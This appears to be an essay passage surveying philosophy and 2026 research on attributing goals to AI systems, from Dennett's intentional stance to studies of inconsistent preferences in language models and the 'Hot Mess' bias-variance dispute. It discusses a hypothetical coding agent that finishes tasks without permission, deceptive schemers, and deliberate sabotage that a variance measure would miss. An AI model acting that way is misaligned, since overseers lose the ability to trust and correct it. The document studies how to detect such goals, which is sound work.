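Dennett describes three strategies for predicting a system's behavior, which he calls stances. In the physical stance, an observer predicts from the system's materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, this assumption fails and the observer has to return to the physical stance.

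The intentional stance is useful when even the design is too complicated to follow. The observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and then what it ought to want. She predicts that it will act to further those goals based on those beliefs. For example, a chess player uses this stance when she expects the computer to leave her knight alone because it would lose a rook by taking it.

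An engineer could take any of the three stances toward the coding agent. She could in principle trace every multiplication in the network. She could reason that the developers trained the agent to stop when it lacks permission, and so expect it to ask. Or she could suppose that it wants the test to pass and believes a missing file is causing the failure, and so expect it to look for the file. Only the last stance gives her a prediction of how the agent will respond to an obstacle that neither she nor the developers had considered.

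Dennett holds that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He applies the strategy to clams and even thermostats, so he doesn't think having an objective requires intelligence or consciousness. On this view, the claim that an AI system has a goal is easier to defend but also less significant.

### Real patterns and their exceptions

No attribution predicts everything, so an interpretationist needs to say how an attribution with many exceptions can still be true. Dennett (1991) approaches this question in *Real Patterns* using pictures made of 900 black or white dots. A program printed each picture as a row of black bars and then corrupted some of the dots at random. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" followed by a list of exceptions takes far fewer.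 Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, even if nobody has thought of that description.

The amount of noise determines how much such a description saves. With 1% of the dots reversed, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits. With a quarter reversed it takes about 730, which still leaves a saving, so the bars are a real pattern even though one dot in four doesn't fit. With half reversed the list takes all 900 bits and no pattern remains. Attributing goals can also be worthwhile when the resulting predictions are only modestly successful. Dennett remarks that the intentional stance usually rules out only about 90% of a chess player's legal moves. If there are 30 legal moves, that leaves three, so the prediction is still uncertain but much better than a guess among all 30.

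Listing the coding agent's choices in its 900 trials also takes 900 bits, one for each choice. The table compares some shorter descriptions, assuming the recipient already knows each trial's context and the two responses on offer.

| Description of the choices | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Every choice listed separately | 900 |
| One ranking for all contexts, with its 400 exceptions | about 899 |
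| One ranking for each context | about 8 |
| An answer for each pair in each context, with no rankings | 9 |

A single ranking barely shortens the record. Three rankings shorten it enormously, but a bare list of nine answers does nearly as well, so most of the saving comes from knowing the context and very little from assuming that the agent ranks its options. The advantage of rankings would grow with more options. With five responses, for example, three rankings would take about 21 bits, while the list of answers would take 30.

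By this standard, several different descriptions of the same behaviour can all be real patterns, because each only has to be shorter than the full listing. Which one an observer should use depends on how many errors she will accept for a shorter description. Dennett contrasts this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that a pattern in behaviour reveals something real only if a process inside the head produces it in pure form and noise then obscures it. Taking the model of one utility function plus noise literally means making Fodor's stronger claim. Dennett's "mild realism" requires only that the pattern be present in the choices, whatever produces it.

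### Irrationality and the principle of charity

The intentional stance starts by assuming that the system is rational. That seems the wrong assumption for a system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the system must choose from all three, the observer can't predict that it will take the best option, because it prefers another option to each one.

Dennett's initial answer is to assume perfect rationality and revise downward as necessary. People forget things, fail to draw conclusions and hold false beliefs, though each false belief needs a particular explanation, such as a lie from someone they had reason to trust. If the coding agent reports that a test failed when it passed, the evaluator might suppose that the agent read an old log. There might then be nothing wrong with the agent's goal or reasoning.

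Sometimes no revision of this kind makes sense of a choice. The observer can then drop to the design stance for that part of the behaviour. For example, if a language model picks whichever option comes first, a habit acquired in training is a better explanation than a preference for the letter A. The model may still have goals that explain other choices.

The remaining possibility is that there is no fact about what the system believes or wants. Dennett tells of a man in a bar who telephoned a biologist to ask whether rabbits were birds, and swore when the biologist said no. Did he really believe that rabbits were birds? In harder cases, two interpretations may fit a person's behaviour about equally well but differ on which actions were mistakes, and Dennett thinks that no deeper fact would make one of them correct. The three rankings that tied for the best fit to the coding agent's pooled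 record are interpretations of this kind, since each implies that a different set of choices were errors.

But in that case the question of what the agent prefers had three answers, which the evaluator found once she recorded the contexts. A system's objective may therefore seem indeterminate only because the evaluator doesn't know enough. Dennett's claim is about everything the system would do, and an evaluator sees only a sample of that. She can say that her data don't favour one objective over another, but she can rarely rule out that there is more to find.

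Dennett's basic rule, to attribute the beliefs and desires that a system ought to have, is a version of the principle of charity. The principle is most closely associated with Donald Davidson, who held that an interpreter must take others to be largely right and consistent. An interpreter needs this assumption because beliefs and desires predict behavior only in combination. A coding agent that reports failure may want to be honest and believe that it has failed. Or it may want to finish the task and believe, absurdly, that sending a report will finish it. Unless the evaluator assumes that most of the agent's beliefs are true, she can reconcile any goal with any choice.

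An evaluator can also be too charitable and keep redefining the options so that no reversal ever counts against the agent. The rule also needs a standard for what a system ought to want. For people, Dennett starts with familiar desires, such as survival, food and comfort, and requires a special explanation for bizarre or harmful ones. The natural equivalent for an AI system is whatever its developers intended it to want. That may be a sensible starting point for everyday prediction, but an evaluator checking whether training produced an unintended goal can't start by assuming it didn't.

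### Whether language models have desires

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply interpretationism to language models. They argue that a system has desires if its behaviour is complex enough and desires best explain it, and that some language models now behave this way. Their most persuasive example is coding agents, which break a large task into smaller ones, write and test code across many files, and change their plan when it fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to meet the user's specification and has beliefs about the current state of the code.

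Against this, they observe that the user supplies the agent's goals and that each session begins without memories of the last. They also cite an argument that training produces a patchwork of tendencies with no clear ranking. But they think instability may be the most serious threat. A slight change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see its actions as different means to a single end. The commuter's three journeys all led to her office. If rephrasing a question had been enough to send her to the beach instead, the goal of getting to work would have explained much less.

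Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps every session creates a new agent, so that a model that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday is two agents, each with steady desires. The objective then belongs to a single conversation, which doesn't account for a model that reverses itself within a session. Alternatively, the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that requires different behaviour on different occasions. Its contradictory statements would then be evidence that it says things it doesn't believe.

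An aim of pleasing the user could explain all nine of the coding agent's choices. A user with a deadline wants the task finished, the owner of an unfamiliar system wants the agent to ask first, and an auditor wants a report. However, an evaluator who has already seen a choice can very easily decide that it was the pleasing one. To test the explanation, the evaluator could ask other people to judge which response each user would prefer, without showing them what the agent did. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question of desires open and call for research on how far models' strategies persist when the prompt changes.

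Lederman and Mahowald are somewhat more favourable. They agree that one can explain a language model's output by its training text, its weights and the task of predicting the next word, but it is hard to derive predictions from that explanation. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model then says that Lu reads French, teaches students and holds office hours. An observer who attributes to the model a belief about Lu's job can quickly predict most of this. Since it is easy to derive mostly accurate predictions from the attribution, an interpretationist has reason to accept it as true.

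Lederman and Mahowald don't think occasional inconsistency undermines the case for attributing beliefs to a model. People shiver and make slips of the tongue, and we explain these by biology without concluding that people have no beliefs. A model's errors may similarly come from its training data. The extent of the inconsistency matters, though. If the model contradicted itself on every further question about Lu, it would have no belief about Lu, and if it did so on every subject, interpretationists would say it had no beliefs at all. Lederman and Mahowald give no figure for how much inconsistency would rule out belief, which is understandable, since the answer depends on how well rival explanations account for the model's behavior.

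The main weakness of their argument is that it compares attributing a belief about Lu to the model only with explanations from neural weights, which are indeed hard to use. An observer could also ask what the model's persona would say about Lu, which is just as easy and gives many of the same predictions. The predictions differ when the prompt calls for another character, such as a liar or a fool. The success of predictions based on the belief about Lu therefore supports attributing that belief to either the model or a persona, but it doesn't settle which.

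### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a statistical comparison. A device hypothesis is a rule that maps what the system observes directly to what it does. An agent hypothesis specifies a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best available step towards it. The observer begins by giving the two families equal probability, and divides each family's share among its members. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

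P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the observed behaviour, weighted by their prior probabilities, and M_d is the same average for the devices. A very flexible family spreads its probability over many possible behaviours, so it gains less when one of its members happens to fit.

The test case was a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ rules. Each agent had one of the balloons as its goal. The table gives each family's total loss in nats, where a lower loss means better predictions.

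| Path of the triangle | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Towards one balloon, then another (agents with a fixed goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path (agents that can switch goals) | 64.5 | 30.3 |

The 66-step route shows how an inefficient system can still count as an agent. The balloon was hard to reach, so reaching it at all was good evidence of a goal. The random path shows that when only two families are compared, the more probable one can still be a poor explanation. Bayes' rule gives a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, but guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have had a loss of 138.6, lower than either family's.

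The change of target matters most for inconsistent systems. Given the same behaviour, the triangle is overwhelmingly likely to be a device if the observer considers only agents with a fixed goal, but overwhelmingly likely to be an agent if she allows agents to change their goal occasionally.

An evaluator would find the same reversal with the coding agent. Agents with a single ranking and occasional random errors do far worse than devices with a separate answer for each of the nine questions. If she allows a different ranking in each context, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible agents and 2⁹ = 512 possible devices, and exactly one of each fits all the choices. With equal weights inside each family, the odds are 512 to 216, or about 2.4 to 1, in favour of an agent. Repeating the trials would not improve these odds, because the two hypotheses that fit make the same predictions for every repetition.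 Offering five responses would raise the odds to about 620 to 1 if the agent still followed a ranking in every context.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how far a goal improves on random guessing. They call the result maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a utility function U and a system that behaves according to a policy π,

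MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ { ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n) } ],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions. In each decision, s is the information available, d is the action taken and n is the number of possible actions. The prediction π_β(d | s) is the logistic choice rule from the noise models, with β setting how reliably the system pursues U. The evaluator tries every value of β and keeps the one that predicts best, so that a clumsy system can still receive a positive score. The name reflects the reason for using this rule. Among all the ways of achieving a given average utility, it picks the most random, and so assumes as little as possible about the system beyond its goal and its competence.

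Suppose that a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns an 80% probability to the mouse going towards the cheese, which gives an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids it also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The score measures how strongly the cheese influences what the mouse does, and the sign of β indicates whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

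MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. In a small simulated world with a cliff, an optimal agent's score for its actual reward fell when they enlarged the area it was trying to reach. This makes sense because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

Suppose the coding agent's utility function assigns fixed values to finish, ask and report, regardless of context. The Bradley-Terry fit showed that no such values predict the pooled choices better than guessing, because the agent picks each response equally often. The best β is therefore zero, and every such utility function scores 0.

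Each context can also be given its own utilities. Under a deadline, with utilities of 2 for finish, 1 for ask and 0 for report, the predicted probability of every observed choice approaches 1 as β grows without limit. The log-probability therefore approaches 0, and the score approaches 0 − ln(1/2) = ln 2 per choice. The other two contexts give the same result.

An agent that followed the cycle on every trial, choosing finish over ask, ask over report and report over finish, would also score 0. Its behaviour would be completely predictable, but no ranking of the three responses would help to predict it. So MEG depends on whether the regularity in an agent's behaviour looks like the pursuit of these outcomes, not on regularity alone.

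The evaluator can also obtain ln 2 from all 900 trials together by letting utility depend on both the response and the context. MacDermott and colleagues recommend something similar for systems that take instructions, because their goal-directedness is fully visible only if the utility function can refer to the instruction. But they warn that any deterministic system has the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the utility functions are flexible enough. Even the perfectly cyclic agent would score ln 2 if utility could also depend on which pair was on offer, so the evaluator has to exclude that dependence for the score to be meaningful.

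### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score such as MEG describes how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

Some of their arguments are weaker than their conclusion. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a strategy as any other, and object that every behaviour is then equally goal-directed towards cheese. But MEG gives every behaviour a score of zero in this case, which is right if the score is meant to measure how strongly the mouse's movements suggest that it is after cheese. They also add a second mouse, so that each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and show that the calculations quickly become unmanageable.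 This is a serious practical problem for studying AI systems that interact, but a quantity that is hard to compute can still be objective.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals can be detected inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They suggest that so many different weights can implement the same goal that networks sharing a goal have no common pattern in their weights, though they accept that the classifier may have been unsuitable. An experiment on raw weights is also weak evidence about a network's internal activity while it runs, which is where researchers found the maze network's cheese channels.

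The argument from granularity is more persuasive. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. All of these goals fit what the mouse has done, but they imply different behavior in other situations. An evaluator has to pick a list of candidate goals before she can calculate anything, and she can't confirm from her measurements that she picked the right list.

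The coding agent gives them less support than it seems to. Its score is either 0 or ln 2 depending on how the evaluator describes the same trials, but the two scores measure different things. The 0 means that no single ranking of the responses helps to predict the agent across all three contexts, and the ln 2 means that within each context, some ranking predicts it perfectly. Two evaluators who measured the same thing would get the same score from the same data. Nor can an evaluator raise the score by dividing up the trials however she likes, because whether a division helps to predict the agent's choices is a fact about the agent. If she sorted the trials by day of the week, and each day had the same mix of contexts, the score would be 0 on every day.

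Another kind of dependence better supports Rajcic and Søgaard. If 80% of the trials had involved a deadline and 10% each of the other contexts, the best single ranking would have scored about 0.25 per choice instead of 0, even though the agent would have behaved exactly as before in every situation. The pooled score therefore depends on the mix of situations as well as on the agent, so an evaluator can't apply it to a different mix.

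Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions prominently. The example supports this modest position better than it supports their title. If an evaluator reports the outcomes she considered, the contexts she distinguished and how often each occurred, others can check her claim. An interpretationist would not require an attribution to be objective in any stronger sense.

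## Is the inconsistency noise or structure?

An evaluator who attributes a single utility function to a system has to treat the choices that depart from it as noise, which contains no information about what the system prefers. On the coalition account, those choices may come from a different subagent, and on the context-indexed account, they may show what the system prefers in a different context.

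More data can help settle this. If independent chance events cause the departures, then as trials accumulate, the choice probabilities will settle on values that fit a single ranking. If the departures have structure, either the probabilities will settle on values that no single ranking fits, or some feature of the situation will predict which way each departure goes. Three studies from 2026 looked for such structure in models' choices, their estimates of what a person would pay, and their mistakes.

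### Testing seven models for a single ranking

Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks have correct answers: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two call for a judgement about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit in the Moral Machine dilemmas.

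Fifty items make 1,225 pairs. The researchers gave the models each pair in both orders and with four different instructions. Two of the instructions also assigned the model a role, such as a professional comedian for the jokes. The researchers labelled the items with random letters so that a bias toward the letter A wouldn't systematically favour any item.

Chawla and colleagues then measured how far the choice probabilities fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If the condition requires A to beat C in at least 80% of trials and A does so in only 60%, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. They averaged the shortfall over all 19,600 sets of three items, counting it as zero wherever the condition held.

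A chooser with one ranking and independent noise would also show some shortfall in a limited number of trials. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve in which the probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the difference in their overall win rates. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from this curve and compared the shortfalls with the real one.

The real shortfall was larger than chance would explain for every reported combination of model and task, even within a single instruction and order. On the Moral Machine, the excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B and 2.6 points for GPT-OSS 20B. On city populations, it was only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B. An evaluator could safely ignore an excess that small, which is statistically significant only because there were so many trials.

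The published procedure does not fully control for labels. The program draws two letters for each pair of items and keeps them for all four instructions and both orders. If a model tends to choose K over T, the item labelled K has an advantage in every trial of that pair, but the same item may be at a disadvantage in its next pair. This could produce stable violations unrelated to the items. Chawla and colleagues did not repeat the test with the same letters for every pair, so some of the shortfall may come from the letters.

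### What the violations rule out

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the choices. This follows if the label effects are small, because such noise implies strong stochastic transitivity. They also state that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy this condition, but that is true only under their narrow definition, in which every option has a fixed score and the noise has the same distribution for all options.

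Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstone model with a separate variance for each outcome. Such a model can violate strong stochastic transitivity, so the average shortfall is not evidence against it. A cycle among majority choices would be evidence against it, and GPT-OSS 20B's choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman form such a cycle.

Economists also use "random utility model" more broadly, for any model in which the chooser's utilities, which may be correlated, vary randomly from trial to trial and the chooser picks the option with the highest utility. Each draw of utilities ranks the options, so such a model is equivalent to a mixture of orderings. Conversely, assigning utilities that match each ranking, such as 2, 1 and 0, turns a mixture of orderings into a random utility model.

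Suppose the coding agent's utilities for finish, ask and report are 2, 1 and 0 on a third of trials, 0, 2 and 1 on another third, and 1, 0 and 2 on the rest. Each response has an average utility of 1, so an evaluator could say that the agent is indifferent between the three and that noise of +1, 0 or −1 in each utility decides its choices. This noise is correlated, since report is always lowest when finish is highest. It reproduces the agent's pooled cycle exactly, with finish chosen over ask, ask over report, and report over finish, each two thirds of the time.

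"Equal utilities plus correlated noise" and "three rankings" make the same predictions about the pooled record. In the first description, though, the noise contains all the information about what the agent prefers, so a developer who took "noise" to mean that the departures were unimportant would be badly misled. Only independent noise makes predictions that differ from those of a mixture, and even correlated noise has to satisfy the triangle condition.

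### Fitting several rankings

Chawla and colleagues next fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, which they call components. On each trial, component k governs the choice with probability πₖ. It picks at random with probability αₖ and otherwise follows its own utilities uₖ, so that

P(A, B) = Σ πₖ { αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp[uₖ(B) − uₖ(A)]) }.

The random picks allow for cases in which a model declines to judge between two people and announces that it will choose arbitrarily.

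They counted components with the formula exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the weight of component k, so components with small weights add little to the count. They also fitted the mixture to human answers to the Moral Machine and found three components, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The formula gives about 2.6 for these weights and would give exactly 3 if they were equal.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
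|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly, meaning that the computer's search for good parameter values did not settle reliably on an answer.

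Because a mixture has more parameters than a single ranking, Chawla and colleagues also tested how well it predicted each fifth of the pairs when fit to the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with or without random picks. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine.

This is the study's best evidence for structure. A bias toward one letter could distort the choice probability for a single pair, but it could not improve predictions for pairs left out of the fit, because the program drew new letters for those.

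The component counts in the table are less certain. The mixture predicted city populations and jokes little or no better than a single ranking, yet most models have about two or more components on those tasks. In tests on simulated data, the procedure reliably recovered up to four components but was less accurate with five. DeepSeek's 4.89 on the Moral Machine and OLMo's 4.86 on city populations are close to the maximum of five, where an error is most likely.

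In nine of the 28 fits, one component has all or nearly all the weight. Several of these models still violate strong stochastic transitivity. For instance, Gemma 3 12B has a single component on city populations but an excess shortfall of 2.4 points. The fit gives no reason to attribute its violations to several rankings. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a mixture from noise that is correlated across comparisons. They acknowledge, too, that they have no independent evidence for the components, such as a matching pattern in the models' reasoning or internal activity.

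Some components look like moral outlooks. The largest human component corresponds to sparing children and pregnant women, and the next largest to sparing doctors and executives at their expense. Gemma 4 31B's only component resembles the largest human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. But one of Gemma 3 12B's components corresponds to sparing pregnant women and sacrificing a child in a stroller, which doesn't match any obvious moral view.

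The factual tasks give a stronger reason for caution. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main component. These rankings conflict over a fact, so they aren't evidence that the model has conflicting values. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning a persistent error about a particular item. The same statistics can result from conflicting values or from patchy knowledge, and the number of components doesn't show which. On the Moral Machine, a model might similarly be unsure what the question means.

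Every comparison was also a separate request to the model, so the data can't show whether a component, once active, would control several choices in the same conversation, as people would usually expect of a subagent.

### Estimates of what a person would pay

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, looked for structure in numerical answers rather than choices. They gave six models a short description of a traveller or tenant, such as someone whose main priority is a low fare, and asked how much that person would pay for various things. The answers are judgements about someone else's preferences, so they give no direct evidence of the models' own preferences. But they can be used to test whether one utility function can summarise a model's judgements, as developers assume when they build software that shops or books on a user's behalf.

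In some questions, Ford and colleagues asked for the most a person would pay for an item. In others, they described two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two offers. They assumed that the utility of an offer is the value of the item minus its price.

Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $300 for flight A and $400 for flight B. If A costs $220 and B costs $360, A would leave her $80 better off and B $40 better off, so B's price would have to fall by $40 to make her indifferent between them. If the model is asked directly what price change would make her indifferent and its answer is a $30 increase, the two results differ by $70, or 24% of the flights' average price. Booking software would choose A if it used the estimated maximum prices and B if it used the direct answer.

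The full test covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of a person for each, making nine sets of questions. The researchers asked each model every question 15 times. For each set, they looked for the item values that best reproduced the model's average answers. They allowed each item to have any value, so the test did not depend on assumptions about how attributes such as travel time or floor area contribute to value. They then checked whether the remaining error was larger than the variation between repeated answers would explain.

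It was larger in all nine sets for five of the six models, and in four sets for Qwen 3.6 27B. The table gives the typical error that remained after the best fit, as a percentage of the average price. The last two columns count the pairs of offers, out of 48, for which the two kinds of question gave significantly different results, and those for which the two clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Different results | Opposite offers |
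|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

Qwen has the fewest significant disagreements but the largest errors for flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied more from one request to the next, which would make any given disagreement harder to distinguish from chance. A low count of significant disagreements can therefore make an erratic model look consistent.

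Ford and colleagues divide each answer into three parts:

answer = value implied by the best-fitting utility function + persistent discrepancy + random variation.

If someone asks the same question many times and averages the answers, the random variation shrinks towards zero, but the persistent discrepancy stays the same size. "Noise" is therefore a reasonable name for the random variation but a poor one for the discrepancy.

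The discrepancy also counts against a mixture with fixed weights. Suppose a model uses one utility function in 60% of its answers and another in 40%, regardless of the question. Its average answer to each question will be 60% of the first function's answer plus 40% of the second's. Since both functions satisfy the rule linking the two kinds of question, so do the weighted averages. Combining several rankings can create cycles in majority choices, but averaging numbers can't create this discrepancy. So whatever produced these answers must have changed with the form of the question.

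An evaluator could account for this by treating the question's format as a context. She could also suppose that the model has one set of values but makes a systematic error in one format, for example by keeping its answer close to any price listed in the question. The results do not favour either explanation.

A model's answers to the same kind of question could also disagree. The researchers compared a model's direct estimate of the difference between two offers with the sum of its estimates along a series of small steps from one to the other. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen. Every model had a larger gap with sixteen steps than with two. The experiment used only four series of offers, but the pattern suggests that small errors in the same direction can add up.

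Some of the misfit may come from assuming that each extra dollar of rent lowers utility by the same amount. A tenant on a tight budget may care more about each extra dollar when the rent is already high. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and Ford and colleagues did not ask any people the same questions. Their results are strong evidence that these models' answers don't come from a single utility function of the assumed form, but they don't show that the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

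### Bias and variance in models' mistakes

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) started from the developer's objective instead of the system's. They asked whether a model that fails to do what its developers intended tends to fail in the same way each time. Consistent failure could indicate that the model is pursuing the wrong goal, while they call a model that fails inconsistently a "hot mess".

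They ran the same model many times on the same task and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much individual results scatter around the average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance. A share of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a share of 1 means its results scatter around the correct one.

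Suppose the developers of the coding agent want it to ask in every context. An evaluator now offers it all three responses at once, and it picks the one it ranks highest in each context, which is finish under a deadline, ask on an unfamiliar system, and report during an audit. She records each choice as three numbers in the order finish, ask, report, with a 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the others, so the target is (0, 1, 0).

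If she pools the contexts, the average choice is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Its squared distance from the target is 1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 2/3, which is the squared bias. Each individual choice is also at a squared distance of 2/3 from the average, so the variance is 2/3 and accounts for 50% of the error. Within each context, the agent makes the same choice every time, so if she analyses the contexts separately, the variance and its share of the error are both zero. The agent's errors therefore count as half incoherent or entirely systematic, depending on whether she recorded the context.

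Hägele and colleagues repeated each task separately, so they would not have pooled contexts as different as these. But some circumstances still varied between runs. In the multiple-choice tests, each run began with a different random set of example questions. In a long programming task, a chance difference in an early step can leave an agent with different files and error messages later on. Its later actions might be a regular response to what it finds, yet they would count towards the variance.

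The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; the MMLU test of academic knowledge; SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and automatic tests check the result; and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. They ran most tasks at least 30 times.

The clearest trend was that variance made up a larger share of a model's error the longer it reasoned or the more actions it took. Longer tasks are often harder, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual from those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer runs.

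A larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced the share for all the models except Sonnet 4. The researchers also averaged o4-mini's answers over up to 32 attempts at a question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and the bias did not change, as the theory predicts. An agent acting in the world can rarely use this remedy, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

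The evidence on model size is mixed. On the easier MMLU questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, the share stayed about the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, researchers trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

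### The dispute over the size of the bias

RobertM (2026) soon criticized the study in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, asking readers to imagine a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but he sees no reason to conclude that such a model won't coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. Variance's share of the error doesn't show how large the error is. A system can also have a share of zero without pursuing anything, as a broken program that always prints the same wrong answer would.

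Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's co-authors, replied that a model with those numbers would put people in a much better position, because if it pursued a goal it had not been trained to pursue, that goal would tend to differ from run to run and change over time. He added that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want.

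The reply works for a system that acts on its unintended goal in most runs, but not for one that rarely does. If a model fails a single pass-or-fail test with probability q, its squared bias is q² and its variance is q(1 − q), so variance makes up 1 − q of the error. That share is 50% for a model that fails half the time and 99% for one that fails once in a hundred runs. It is 99% whether the model sabotages that one run deliberately or slips by accident. So when failures are rare, a high variance share is not evidence that they are aimless.

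Under the same formula, a higher failure rate on a single test lowers the share, so models failing more often doesn't by itself explain the larger share on longer tasks. The difference might still reflect how the failures are distributed. If most of the errors on short tasks came from a few questions that a model always got wrong, those errors would be mostly bias. Comparisons between longer and shorter runs of the same question are less vulnerable to this problem. RobertM accepts that the study could honestly have reported a link between incoherence and task length.

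His objections to the claims about size are stronger. He points out that for Gemma 3, another model family the study tested, the share fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. He also argues that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal, so the experiment is little evidence about whether advanced systems will have wrong goals. This seems right, because bias measures distance from the developer's target, and a model can miss that target consistently if it has a different goal or if it lacks the ability to reach it.

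After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues changed their term from "incoherence" to the narrower "error-incoherence". In their revised summary, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and call the finding about length their most robust. They still present the results as a piece of evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for, but they make an exception for badly chosen training objectives. A model that learned such an objective perfectly would be consistently wrong, and they believe their own tasks involved little of this problem.

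That evidence is modest. The models date from the summer of 2025, older than the Claude, Gemini and GPT models that Ford and colleagues tested a year later, and the trends may have changed since. The measure also requires a known correct answer, so it can't be applied directly to a hidden or open-ended goal. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the variance may combine at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

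### When "noise" is an adequate word

Variation between runs does not show that the inconsistency is noise, because the model may follow one of several orderly patterns, with chance selecting which one. Hägele and colleagues measured how much results vary but did not test whether anything predicts the variation. Chawla and colleagues did test this, and in their data the choice probabilities for some pairs of options helped predict those for other pairs in a way that a single ranking missed.

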